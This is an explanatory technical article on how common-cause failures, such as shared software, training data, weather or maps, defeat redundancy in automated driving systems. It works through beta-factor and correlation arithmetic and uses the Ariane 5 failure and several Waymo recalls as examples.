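# Common-cause failures that defeat redundancy in automated driving systems

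## What redundancy in a driverless vehicle is for, and how one cause can defeat it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all of the driving without a human driver, within stated limits such as certain streets, weather conditions or hours of the day. Robotaxis and some driverless lorries use these systems. Because nobody sits ready at the wheel, builders add redundancy, which means having more than one way to do a safety task so that it can still be done if one way fails. They fit a second computer, a second steering motor, a second set of brakes and several kinds of sensor.

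Backup components help only if they do not all fail together. A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components from a shared cause, such as a dead battery that fed both computers, or an error in a program that both computers run. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the nuclear industry began publishing methods for the problem in 1975, and nearly every functional-safety standard now requires designers to allow for it. The problem is awkward for driverless vehicles because much of their safety-critical work happens in software, and identical copies of a program contain the same errors.

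### Why a driverless car cannot just switch a failed part off

A car with a driver can tolerate the loss of a function. If the electrical assistance in the power steering fails, control reverts to manual steering and the driver turns a heavier wheel. The trade publication Electronics360 gives this as an example of fail-safe design, in which a faulty function shuts down and leaves the system in a harmless state. The state is harmless because the driver can still steer. Without a driver, the same failure leaves a moving vehicle that nobody is steering. A second steering motor prevents this by making the steering fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault.

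Schorn (2021), in a thesis on fail-operational architectures, requires a system to keep operating after a single failure only long enough to hand control to a human driver or bring the vehicle automatically into a safe state. A vehicle with no driver on board has only the second option. The parts supplier Continental therefore offers a second, independent control unit that can also stop the car.

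That manoeuvre ends in the minimal risk condition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines this as a stable, stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash. At levels 4 and 5, the two highest on the engineering society SAE's widely used scale of driving automation, the ADS rather than a human is responsible for reaching this condition (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2022).

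A driverless vehicle must keep at least some ability to drive after a fault, because stopping on the spot could be very risky in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*). How it should stop depends on the vehicle and the fault. In *Minimal risk condition*, a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, a car on a fast road with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow town shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) might stop at once. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

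Regulators have left the choice of where a vehicle stops fairly open. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under proposed guidance for those rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. It can stop in the lane, on the shoulder, somewhere beyond the next exit or in the nearest parking spot.

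Stopping in the lane requires brakes, plus steering if the lane bends. Reaching the shoulder requires working sensors beside and behind the vehicle, a computer that can plan a lane change, and steering until the manoeuvre is over. A better stopping place therefore requires more of the ADS to keep working, so there are more places where one cause can disable both the main equipment and its backup.

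### From the sensors to the wheels

This section uses the robotaxi company Waymo's ADS as its example because Waymo describes it publicly in enough detail. Other makers' systems differ in specifics, but the order of the stages is close to the general scheme that Törngren and colleagues use: monitor the surroundings, analyse them, plan, execute.

Before a trip, Waymo maps the area down to its lane markers, kerbs and crosswalks. During the trip, the vehicle compares this high-definition map with live sensor data to determine exactly where it is, which is called localization. Two inertial measurement units, which track the vehicle's motion, cross-check each other, and either can take over from the other. Waymo's published list of backups does not include a second map.

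The sensors provide real redundancy because cameras, lidar and radar rely on different physics. Cameras pick out traffic lights and construction zones, sometimes from hundreds of metres away. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture. Radar measures distance and speed with millimetre waves and remains effective in rain, fog and snow. The number of sensors, however, is a poor guide to redundancy. A Jaguar I-PACE in Waymo's fleet carries 29 cameras, but they are not 29 independent ways of noticing a pedestrian, because their pictures all go to the same perception software, which turns raw signals into identified vehicles, cyclists, people and signs. Waymo's newer hardware also runs neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to merge camera, lidar and radar data, according to the company's *A look under our trunk* (2026).

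Prediction software then estimates the paths that each nearby road user might take, and planning software picks the vehicle's own trajectory, speed and lane. At this stage, builders usually duplicate the computer. According to Waymo (2016), the second computer's only job in 2016 was to watch the main one and, if needed, pull over or stop the vehicle, while avoiding bad places such as the middle of an intersection. The company's product page still describes a secondary computer in that role. Its August 2026 account of newer hardware instead describes a design like two independent engines, which normally share the work as one unit, with one taking over if the other has a fault. Waymo does not state in that account whether both halves run the same software, which is the first thing to establish when assessing the risk of common-cause failure.

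Of the systems on Waymo's list, the separate collision-avoidance system comes closest to providing a second assessment of the road. It monitors the road ahead and behind, and can slow or stop the car if the primary system does not respond.

Actuation, the physical turning and braking, has the most thorough duplication. The steering has a second motor with its own controller and power supply, and a full secondary braking system can stop the vehicle. Each critical driving system also has an independent power source. Automotive Fleet reported that Daimler took the same approach in a truck chassis for driverless use, with redundant brakes, steering, low-voltage power and network communications.

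In remote assistance, staff outside the vehicle respond to its requests for help or suggest a path over a data link, usually without steering it. Under the European Commission's rules, a remote intervention operator may request that the ADS start a minimal risk manoeuvre, or may confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS has proposed while stationary, but may not drive. Such an operator can help a stranded vehicle but cannot substitute for an ADS that has lost its brakes or misread the road.

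According to these descriptions, the duplicated parts are mostly hardware, and the public knows much less about the map, perception and planning. Törngren and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2018 about the safety reports of General Motors and Waymo. Both companies said they duplicated all critical subsystems but gave little detail on how they handle different types of fault or what happens when duplicates disagree.

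### Random faults and systematic faults

A redundant system has two or more channels, each a complete path from input to output that can do a safety task without the others. A traveller who sets two alarm clocks has two channels for waking up. The channels need not be equally capable. In the design that Törngren and colleagues propose, one channel does the normal driving, and a simpler supervisor channel can do little more than bring the vehicle to a safe stop.

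A random fault occurs when a part breaks by chance, as when a component in one of two clocks burns out overnight. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* explains that IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, attributes such failures to physical degradation of the hardware. Duplication protects well against them, because the second clock's components have no particular reason to burn out on the same night. If each of two computers fails on one trip in 10,000, and their failures are unrelated, both fail on the same trip about once in 100 million trips. The actual risk is lower still, because the spare has to last only from the first failure until the vehicle has stopped.

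A systematic fault is a mistake in design, data or specification that is present in every copy. Suppose both clocks are the same model, and the maker programmed the wrong date for the change to summer time. On the morning of the change, both ring an hour late. A third clock of the same model would also ring late, and so would a new replacement. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the online dictionary of the body that publishes IEC 61508, includes in its definition that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar can remove the cause.

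Two identical driving computers are like the clocks. Both receive the same scene, run the same program and produce the same error at the same moment. Similarly, two robotaxis with the same software once struck the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. The second copy doesn't protect against this kind of fault, and it may even do some harm if people trust the answer because the copies agree.

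Many systems look for faults by comparing two channels. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the car industry's functional-safety standard, gives examples of how this check can fail. In one, a system has two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors drift in the same direction, the difference stays small and the system keeps using the wrong temperature. Comparing the outputs of two lockstep processors at every cycle also misses any error that both make in exactly the same way. ISO calls this a common-mode failure, a common-cause failure in which the parts also fail in the same manner.

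Engineers can estimate the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy. They cannot do so for systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to foresee, according to a note in IEC 61508 that the mailing-list post *Systematic and random error in systems* reproduces. A manufacturer can therefore estimate fairly well how likely a steering motor is to burn out, but has no comparably reliable estimate of how likely the planning software is to contain a bad assumption about roadworks.

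Some problems involve no broken part or obvious mistake. For example, direct sunlight can hide an object from a camera that is working as designed. Törngren and colleagues classify such performance limitations separately from random and systematic faults, and note that they appear only in particular situations and never disappear entirely. These limitations matter for redundancy because a low sun can shine into every forward camera at once.

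### Common-cause failures and cascading failures

"Random" and "systematic" describe where a fault comes from, while "common-cause" and "cascading" describe how two failures are connected. In a common-cause failure, one event or root cause directly disables both channels. For example, if the two alarm clocks run off the mains, a power cut stops both, even though neither clock is faulty. In a cascading failure, one channel fails and causes the other to fail, as when the first clock short-circuits and trips the breaker that feeds the second.

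Cascading and common-cause failures are harder to separate than the clock example suggests. ISO defines them separately but notes that a cascading failure can be one of the root causes of a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen report that after almost five decades of analysis there is still no generally accepted definition of a common-cause failure. The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. A barrier between the channels, such as a separate breaker for each clock, stops a cascade but doesn't protect the clocks from a power cut across the whole street.

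Rausand and Lundteigen split a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which makes it easier to look for. The root cause is the basic reason an item fails. The coupling factor is whatever exposes all the items to that cause, such as the same design, software, environment, location, procedures or maintenance staff. Waymo, for example, cools its driving computer through the vehicle's liquid cooling system. If both halves of the computer depended on a single cooling loop, a leak would be the root cause and the loop the coupling factor. Designers could address the leak with sturdier hoses, or the coupling with a second loop.

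Some shared causes act as a shock and hit every channel at the same instant, while others, such as heat, humidity or vibration, wear the channels down over time. A second failure is dangerous if it occurs after the first but before the vehicle has finished stopping. Two unrelated random failures rarely occur that close together, but two failures from one shock nearly always do.

In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) of NASA's Ames Research Center states that no amount of redundancy can bring the total probability of failure below the probability of a common-cause failure. According to Jones, common-cause failures are typically a tenth of all failures, and where they are significant, using more than two or three identical units usually adds little. The one-tenth figure describes engineered systems in general, so it is at best a rough guide for an ADS, but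 the reasoning can be applied more safely. A highly redundant system rarely fails completely, and when it does, the reason is usually a common cause, because the spares can cover for independent failures.

The obvious response is to build the channels differently, which engineers call design diversity. This helps, but Törngren and colleagues ask what the vehicle should do if two different channels are both active and disagree. Disagreement between identical computers at least shows that one of them has broken, whereas different computers may disagree because they interpret an ambiguous scene differently, and the vehicle still has to either brake or not.

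Diversity in one place also leaves the channels coupled in others. The shared causes that matter most for driverless vehicles are these:

- Software: two computers that run the same program make the same mistake on the same input.
- Requirements: separate teams can write separate programs and still share whatever error or gap was in the specification that both teams followed.
- Training data: neural networks that learned from similar examples tend to miss the same unusual objects.
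- Weather: fog, heavy rain, snow or glare can degrade several kinds of sensor during the same few minutes.
- The map: an error in a stored map reaches every channel that uses the map to locate the vehicle or to interpret the road.
- Hardware and power: channels with different software may still depend on one chip design, clock signal, operating system or battery.
- The human backup: a safety driver or remote operator may be inattentive or overloaded at the very moment when the automation needs help.
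- The network: one failed mobile network, cloud service or city power supply can affect every vehicle in a fleet at once.

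## How dependence between failures changes the arithmetic

If two computers each fail on one trip in 10,000, the earlier figure of one double failure in 100 million trips holds only if their failures are unrelated. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that also stops the other computer, both fail about once in a million trips, which is 100 times as often.

### Two channels

If each of two channels has probability p of failing on a given trip, the probability that both fail is p multiplied by the probability that the second fails on a trip where the first has failed. If the channels are independent, the first channel's failure doesn't change the probability that the second fails, so the product is p².

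For dependent channels, engineers need a number for how strongly the errors of the two occur on the same inputs. That number is the error correlation, ρ (rho), which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for independent channels. To get from ρ to a failure probability, score each channel 1 on a trip where it fails and 0 on every other trip. The covariance of the two scores is the probability of a double failure minus p². Each score has a variance of p(1 − p), and for two equally reliable channels the correlation is the covariance divided by that variance:

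ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p²

The last step drops the factor (1 − p), which is almost exactly 1 when failures are rare. Dividing the resulting approximation by p shows that once one channel has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is about ρ + p. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) use the approximation for joint failure to ask whether backup networks make a driverless car easier to test.

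If each channel fails on one trip in 10,000, as above (p = 0.0001), two independent channels both fail with probability 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million. A correlation of 0.01 raises this to about 1 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the ρp term. At a correlation of 0.6, both fail on about 60 trips in a million, compared with 100 for a single computer, so adding the second computer reduces failures by less than a factor of two. Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.6 between image-recognition networks, even for their most diverse pairs, so a correlation that high is plausible.

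Once ρ is well above p, improving the channels also helps less. Cutting each channel's failure probability tenfold cuts the pair's a hundredfold if the channels are independent, but only tenfold if the ρp term dominates and ρ stays the same. Negative correlation can't make up for this, because its lowest possible value, reached when the channels never fail together, is about −p, here −0.0001.

In the Intel paper *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) made the industry's case for redundancy with the p² formula. Weast imagines a car with two sensing channels, one using only cameras and the other radar and lidar, each as good as a human driver. By Weast's figure, humans cause an injury crash in about 2 of every 100,000 hours of driving. Squaring that rate gives 4 in 10 billion, 50,000 times lower than the human rate. If the two channels' failures had a correlation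 of 0.01, the advantage would fall to about 100 times.

Even a small correlation between failures can make a system miss Weast's engineering target of at least 10 million hours between dangerous sensing failures. Two independent channels that each go 10,000 hours between failures would together reach 100 million hours. With a correlation of 0.01, they would reach only about 1 million, a tenth of the target. Weast criticises designs that merge all sensors into one channel for lacking independence, but the calculation assumes that the two channels are independent.

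### The beta factor and the floor under redundancy

Reliability engineers met this problem in valves, pumps and detectors long before anyone built a robotaxi. Their usual tool is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause which also takes out the other channel. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, describe how the model splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common-cause part, βλ. For n identical channels, any one of which is enough to keep the system working, the probability of losing them all is roughly

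P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

For two channels, this is almost the correlation formula with β in place of ρ. But analysts estimate β by sorting failure reports by cause, while ρ measures how often errors coincide, whatever the cause.

Extra channels shrink only the second term. With p = 0.0001 and β = 5%, two channels both fail on about 5,009 trips in a billion, 5,000 from the common cause and 9 from coincidence. A third channel removes practically all of the coincidental failures but none of the common-cause ones. With any number of channels, the system can never be more than 1/β, or 20, times as reliable as one channel. This is the floor that Jones describes.

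In one respect the model is too pessimistic, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel. In practice a power surge may destroy two units of four. *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy*, a NASA presentation (Harden, 2017), uses a finer method, with a separate common-cause fraction for each size of group. Its example is a spacecraft data line that fails with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The probability that every line fails is 1 in 14,300 with two lines, 1 in 24,300 with three, 1 in 39,700 with four and 1 in 233,200 with eight. The floor set by shared causes therefore falls as lines are added, because a shared cause has to disable more of them, but it falls slowly. If the eight lines failed independently, the probability of losing all of them would be 1 in 10²⁴. Harden's starting failure rate is only illustrative, and the fractions come from nuclear power plants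 because the space industry had too little data.

Beta factors for most equipment are also estimated indirectly. IEC 61508 provides a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions about physical separation, diversity, staff training, temperature control and similar matters. The score gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for logic units, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. An older method, published by Humphreys in 1987, uses expert judgement to weigh eight factors and can give a β from 0.01% to 30%. Hauge and colleagues complain that the IEC checklist is rather insensitive, because a designer can improve the separation between redundant components and get the same β as before.

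Hauge and colleagues then checked such values against experience. They and people who ran the equipment reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, looking for components of the same type that had failed from the same cause. The values they suggest range from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with the 5% to 7% assumed in the industry's handbook. If the new figures are right, many redundant safety systems were two to four times more likely to fail than their designers had calculated.

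Even these figures depend heavily on how β is estimated. Among 346 level transmitters, the reviewers found 54 dangerous failures that went undetected until a test or a real demand. Thirteen of them belonged to three common-cause events, in which 9, 2 and 2 transmitters failed. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. A second estimator treats each event as the loss of a pair, whatever its size, and gives 13%. A third accounts for group size and gives 18%, but the reviewers had to guess that each group contained nine transmitters.

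None of these numbers fits a driverless vehicle well. The oil-industry equipment mostly sits idle until an emergency, and operators test it about once a year. If one test finds two failed detectors, the review counts them as having failed together, even if the failures were months apart. In a vehicle, a second failure matters if it occurs within the seconds or minutes needed to stop. Slow corrosion therefore contributes more to β on an oil platform than it would on the road. The review also left out logic units, the equipment most similar to a driving computer. For a mistake in a program that both computers run, the shared fraction is close to 100%, which is higher than any checklist of this kind can produce.

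### Voting among three channels

With two channels, the designer has to decide what happens when they disagree. If either channel can trigger the brakes, the car brakes for every false alarm from either one. If braking requires both, the car fails to brake for any pedestrian that either one misses. The usual compromise is two-out-of-three voting, in which the car follows whatever at least two of three channels report.

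A two-out-of-three system gives the wrong answer when two or more channels are wrong. If the channels fail independently, each with probability p, this happens with probability 3p² − 2p³. For small p that is about 3p², because any of three pairs of channels could fail. At p = 0.0001 it is 3 in 100 million, three times the failure probability of a two-channel system where either channel is enough, but the vote also protects against false alarms.

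Dependence makes the failure rate of a majority vote harder to calculate, because the correlations between pairs of channels are not enough to determine it. Suppose that each of three channels fails on 100 trips in a million and every pair has a correlation of 0.6, so that any two channels share about 60 failures. If all three share the same 60, the majority is wrong on 60 trips. But all three may instead fail together on only 20 trips, with each pair failing on another 40 without the third. Each channel still has 100 failures and each pair still shares 60, but the majority is wrong on 140 trips, which is more than the 100 on which a single channel would fail.

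Calculating a single figure requires an assumption about how the failures cluster. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to shorten road tests, describes two models that researchers have applied to groups of car sensors. The binomial model treats sensor errors as independent. The beta-binomial model lets the error probability vary between situations but gives all the sensors the same probability in any one situation, so a hard scene is hard for all of them. The figures below are for the running example and use the beta-binomial model for the voting row wherever ρ is above zero.

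| System failures per million trips (each channel alone: 100) | Independent | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels, either one is enough | 0.01 | 1 | 60 |
| Three channels, majority vote | 0.03 | 3 | 90 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the owner of three channels gets a system that is 10% more reliable than one.

Some of the literature is more hopeful. In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (2017), Berk, Kroll and colleagues modelled the merging of car sensors as a majority vote and concluded that testing their reliability on the road is feasible if the errors are only weakly dependent. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the vision-chip company Mobileye, proposes three sensing subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The subsystems need only be approximately independent,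 meaning that two of them may miss the same danger up to c times as often as independent ones would. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability p, the vote misses it with probability at most 3cp². Mobileye's target is one safety-critical mistake in a billion, and by this reasoning about 100,000 test examples for each subsystem could replace a billion for the whole system.

How demanding this is depends on c, which is about 1 + ρ/p, where ρ is the correlation. If p is 1 in 100,000, a correlation of 0.01 makes c about 1,000, and the argument for the smaller test fails. Even a c of 10, which may sound generous, allows a correlation of only 0.00009. The paper defends its assumption on physical grounds. Bad weather impairs cameras and metal objects confuse radar, so those two rarely err together. Fog impairs both cameras and lidar, but the camera tends to miss objects while the lidar tends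 to report objects that aren't there, and the scheme counts these two kinds of mistake separately. This is a sensible reason to expect a low correlation, but it falls far short of justifying one below 0.0001.

A simulation study seems at first to contradict all this. Julitz, Tordeux and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Redundant M-Out-Of-N Architectures With Dependent Components*, simulated systems of three components and gradually turned up the dependence, from none to complete. They ran about ten million simulated lifetimes for each setting. When one working component was enough, dependence always shortened the system's life. When the system needed all three, dependence lengthened it, since failures that coincide leave longer gaps between them. Two-out-of-three systems gave mixed results. In the simplest model the average time to failure rose with dependence while the most common time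 to failure fell. (The paper's conclusion swaps these two, but the version in its results fits the arithmetic.)

The average life rises with dependence because the simulation runs the components until they fail, without repair. The components have a constant failure rate, so the second of three independent ones fails, on average, after five-sixths of a single component's average life. Three components that always fail together last as long as a single one, so their average life is longer. Voting beats a single component while each component is more likely than not to be working. Any sensible road use of a regularly checked vehicle falls well within that period, during which dependence reduces the benefit of voting.

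### Testing a system that relies on independence

Independence matters for testing as well as design, because a manufacturer can seldom observe enough driving to measure the failure rate of the complete system. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated what measuring it directly would require for the perception software of a car in Germany. Road traffic there killed about 4 people per billion kilometres in 2019, so human drivers cover at least 250 million kilometres per death. The study's most favourable scenario assumes that the automated car should be ten times safer than a human and that perception errors may account for half of the remaining risk, which gives a tolerable rate of one fatal perception failure in 5 billion kilometres. It also assumes that one labelled camera image for every ten metres is enough.

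To show with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below some limit, a tester needs a number of failure-free trials equal to about 3 divided by that limit. If the true probability were at the limit, a run that long would be failure-free only 5% of the time. Here this means 15 billion kilometres and 1.5 trillion labelled images. At the lowest labelling cost in the study, labelling the images would cost more than €1 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

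Suppose that the car has two independent networks, either of which would detect the other road user. Their failure probabilities multiply, so each network only has to achieve the square root of the tolerable failure probability, which is one failure in about 71,000 kilometres. Testing both takes 52 million images, including a few extra because both tests have to give the correct result. Labelling them would cost roughly €40 million, which a car company could afford.

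If the two networks' failures have a correlation ρ of 0.01, the probability of a double failure is about ρp, where p is the probability that each network fails. Each network can then fail at most 100 times as often as the target for the whole system, or once in 50 million kilometres. The number of images needed rises to about 37 billion, some 700 times as many as if the failures were independent. Adding a third network with similarly weak correlations reduces this to about 5 billion.

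The manufacturer would therefore like to show that the correlation is far below 0.01. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that ρ has to be about as small as p to keep most of the savings. The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so measuring ρ to a precision of about p takes a number of samples proportional to 1/p². Because p² is the tolerable failure probability of the whole system, testing the system directly also takes a number of samples proportional to 1/p², so proving that the networks are independent enough takes about as much data as testing the system without assuming anything.

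The derivation uses a large-sample formula that may be unreliable for events this rare, but a cruder argument reaches the same conclusion. Suppose two channels each fail on one trip in 10,000. A tester can collect failures of the first channel and measure the fraction that the second shared. If 300 such failures include no double failure, the shared fraction is probably below 1%. Collecting them takes about 3 million trips, which is feasible. Showing that the shared fraction is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 failures of the first channel and therefore 300 million trips, as many as testing the pair directly against a limit of 1 double failure in 100 million trips.

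A fairly small amount of testing can rule out strong dependence, but testing cannot establish the near-perfect independence that the p² formula needs. The rest of the case for independence has to come from analysing the design. Betschinske and colleagues report that ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, lets a manufacturer lower the test targets for redundant channels only where they have no failure modes in common. Someone therefore has to analyse the channels for shared weaknesses or include the dependence in the statistical model. The review adds that this usually works only for parts of a function, because a second, fully independent channel for something as complex as automatic emergency braking is typically neither affordable nor desirable.

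Other research tries to lower the cost of each kilometre of data. Berk (2018) calls the impossibly large test effort the "approval trap" and proposes estimating sensors' error rates by comparing redundant sensors with one another, which could reduce the need for human labels. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried this on Waymo driving data in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*. Their estimates came close to the sensors' real reliability but were not robust to changes in the method's settings. Even a robust method would have difficulty with common-cause failures, because if every sensor misses the same cyclist, comparing them cannot distinguish that moment from an empty road without some further assumption.

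### What an average correlation hides

A single value of ρ is an average over all the conditions in which it was measured, but the dependence can come almost entirely from a few rare ones. Suppose that one trip in 1,000 runs into dense fog, where each of two channels fails with a probability of 9%, and that on all other trips each fails once in 100,000. Each channel then averages one failure in 10,000 trips, as before. Even if the channels fail independently of each other both in fog and in clear weather, both fail on about 8 trips in a million. That is roughly 800 times the p² figure, and the correlation over all trips is about 0.08. The channels fail together because the same trips are hard for both. Researchers who study independently written software describe this with a difficulty function, which assigns each input a probability of failure.

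The average of 0.08 does not describe either clear or foggy trips. Both channels fail on one trip in 10 billion in clear weather and on about one in 120 in fog. A team that tested only in clear weather would correctly measure a correlation of zero for those conditions. The average also does not apply to cities with different amounts of fog. If one trip in 100 were foggy, the same vehicle would have about 80 double failures in a million trips.

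Real networks show this unevenness too, and the dependence is sometimes strongest in the easier cases. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted test images by how uncertain two networks were about them. For one pair, built and trained as differently as the study allowed, the correlation was 0.65 over all images, 0.99 among those on which the networks were most confident, and 0.23 among those on which they were least confident. A supervisor that relied on the networks' uncertainty would have had little warning of the errors they shared.

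The measured correlation may miss some shared causes. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the algorithms that merge sensor data often assume that cameras, lidar and radar degrade independently. A software fault can freeze or delay the data before it is merged, and a calibration fault can shift objects to the wrong position while every sensor still appears healthy. A correlation measured on freshly calibrated test cars would not include the effects of either fault.

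*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy more by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers than by the number of sensors. For the arithmetic, this means using a separate p and ρ for each condition, such as fog, low sun or roadworks. This is the better way to calculate, but it makes the shortage of data worse. In the fog example, 3 million trips would produce the 300 failures needed for a rough overall check, but only 3,000 of those trips would be foggy, and nearly all the double failures would occur on them.

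## The same software running in every channel

Driving computers that run the same program share every fault in it. Each fault makes the program give the wrong output for certain inputs, and the copies in one vehicle nearly always receive those inputs together. If three copies vote, they then agree on the wrong output, and the result looks the same as a vote in which all three have interpreted the scene correctly.

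Small differences between the copies occasionally let one avoid a fault that affects another. Some faults depend on the exact timing of two operations, and some scenes trigger a fault so narrowly that a slightly later camera frame does not. The copies then disagree, and a comparison catches the error. Most design mistakes don't depend on such small differences, so they usually affect every copy in the same way.

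### Ariane 5 flight 501

The standard example is the first Ariane 5, a European Space Agency (ESA) rocket that veered off course, broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems to track its orientation and motion, each with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. Their hardware and software were identical. One was active while the other ran alongside it, ready to take over if the rocket's main computer detected a failure. According to *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the official inquiry board (Lions, 1996), the backup shut down first, and the active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.

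The fault was in a routine that aligns the unit before launch. Its output is useless after liftoff, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement from the previous rocket, Ariane 4. If an Ariane 4 countdown stopped in its last seconds, keeping the routine running let the launch crew restart the countdown without waiting at least 45 minutes for a normal alignment. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

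During those 40 seconds, the routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit format that cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. The developers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but protected only four of them to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin, but for this variable that was true only on Ariane 4's trajectory.

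The calculation that failed was not needed, so the error did not have to destroy the rocket, but the specification required the unit to report any such error and shut down its processor. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so far from its direction of travel that the airflow tore it apart.

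The order in which the units failed made no difference. If the active unit had failed first, the main computer would have switched to the backup, which would have failed about a twentieth of a second later. A third identical unit would have failed too.

Lions traces the shutdown rule to a culture of planning only for random hardware failures. Switching off a broken processor and using the spare is sensible, but here the rule switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment". Testing missed the problem because the unit's specification didn't include the Ariane 5 trajectory, and the full-flight simulations used a software model instead of the real unit. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's actual software with the recorded trajectory and reproduced the failure.

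The board recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct, which reversed the project's approach. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists planned corrections that included switching off the alignment routine after lift-off, keeping the processor running when it detects a fault, and testing the real electronics on simulated trajectories. Furniss, writing for the aviation outlet FlightGlobal, put the possible cost at up to $320 million. ESA did not announce a second unit with different software.

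A driverless car could fail in the same way if an unusual scene crashed the perception program on its main computer and the backup computer ran the same program. A backup that only has to stop the car can avoid this if it can brake and steer without that program. Ariane's units reported that they had failed, but a driving program that misjudges a scene usually keeps running and reports nothing, so even a good switching rule would not activate the backup.

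### One defect in thousands of cars

Waymo's recalls show that copies of the same software in different vehicles can all have the same defect. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. In each of the reports discussed here, Waymo estimates that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect. In a recall for a badly made part, the defect may be in only some of the vehicles.

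In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software incorrectly predicted how the pickup would move, and a Waymo car hit it from behind. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody. The same software was running in 444 vehicles, and Waymo corrected it with an update.

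On 11 April 2026, a Waymo vehicle drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. The ADS had not recognised the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some mitigations in place, but on 18 May seven of its vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these entries to a failure to recognise the construction zone, to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards and slows the vehicle when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a vehicle that has entered a zone.

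In the third case, the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly, so better sensors could hardly have helped. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle, which TTNews places in San Antonio, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with either the fifth or the sixth generation of the company's ADS, so the newer hardware had not removed the defect. As a temporary remedy, Waymo stopped its vehicles from operating at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, partly by changing their maps. Maps also played a part in a 2024 recall after a car hit a utility pole.

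Unlike two copies of the software inside one car, the two cars in Phoenix approached the pickup minutes apart, presumably from slightly different positions and in different traffic. Both still hit it, which suggests that the software failed on a fairly broad set of inputs. The reports don't give the number of Waymo vehicles that passed the same hazards safely, so they don't contain enough data to calculate a correlation.

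They are also only indirect evidence about backups inside a vehicle, because Waymo does not describe in them what each car's second computer or separate collision-avoidance system did. Those systems did not stop the two cars from hitting the pickup or the thirteen from entering the construction zones. A collision-avoidance system detects imminent crashes, so it may have had nothing to react to in an empty closed lane.

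### Copies within a vehicle and copies across a fleet

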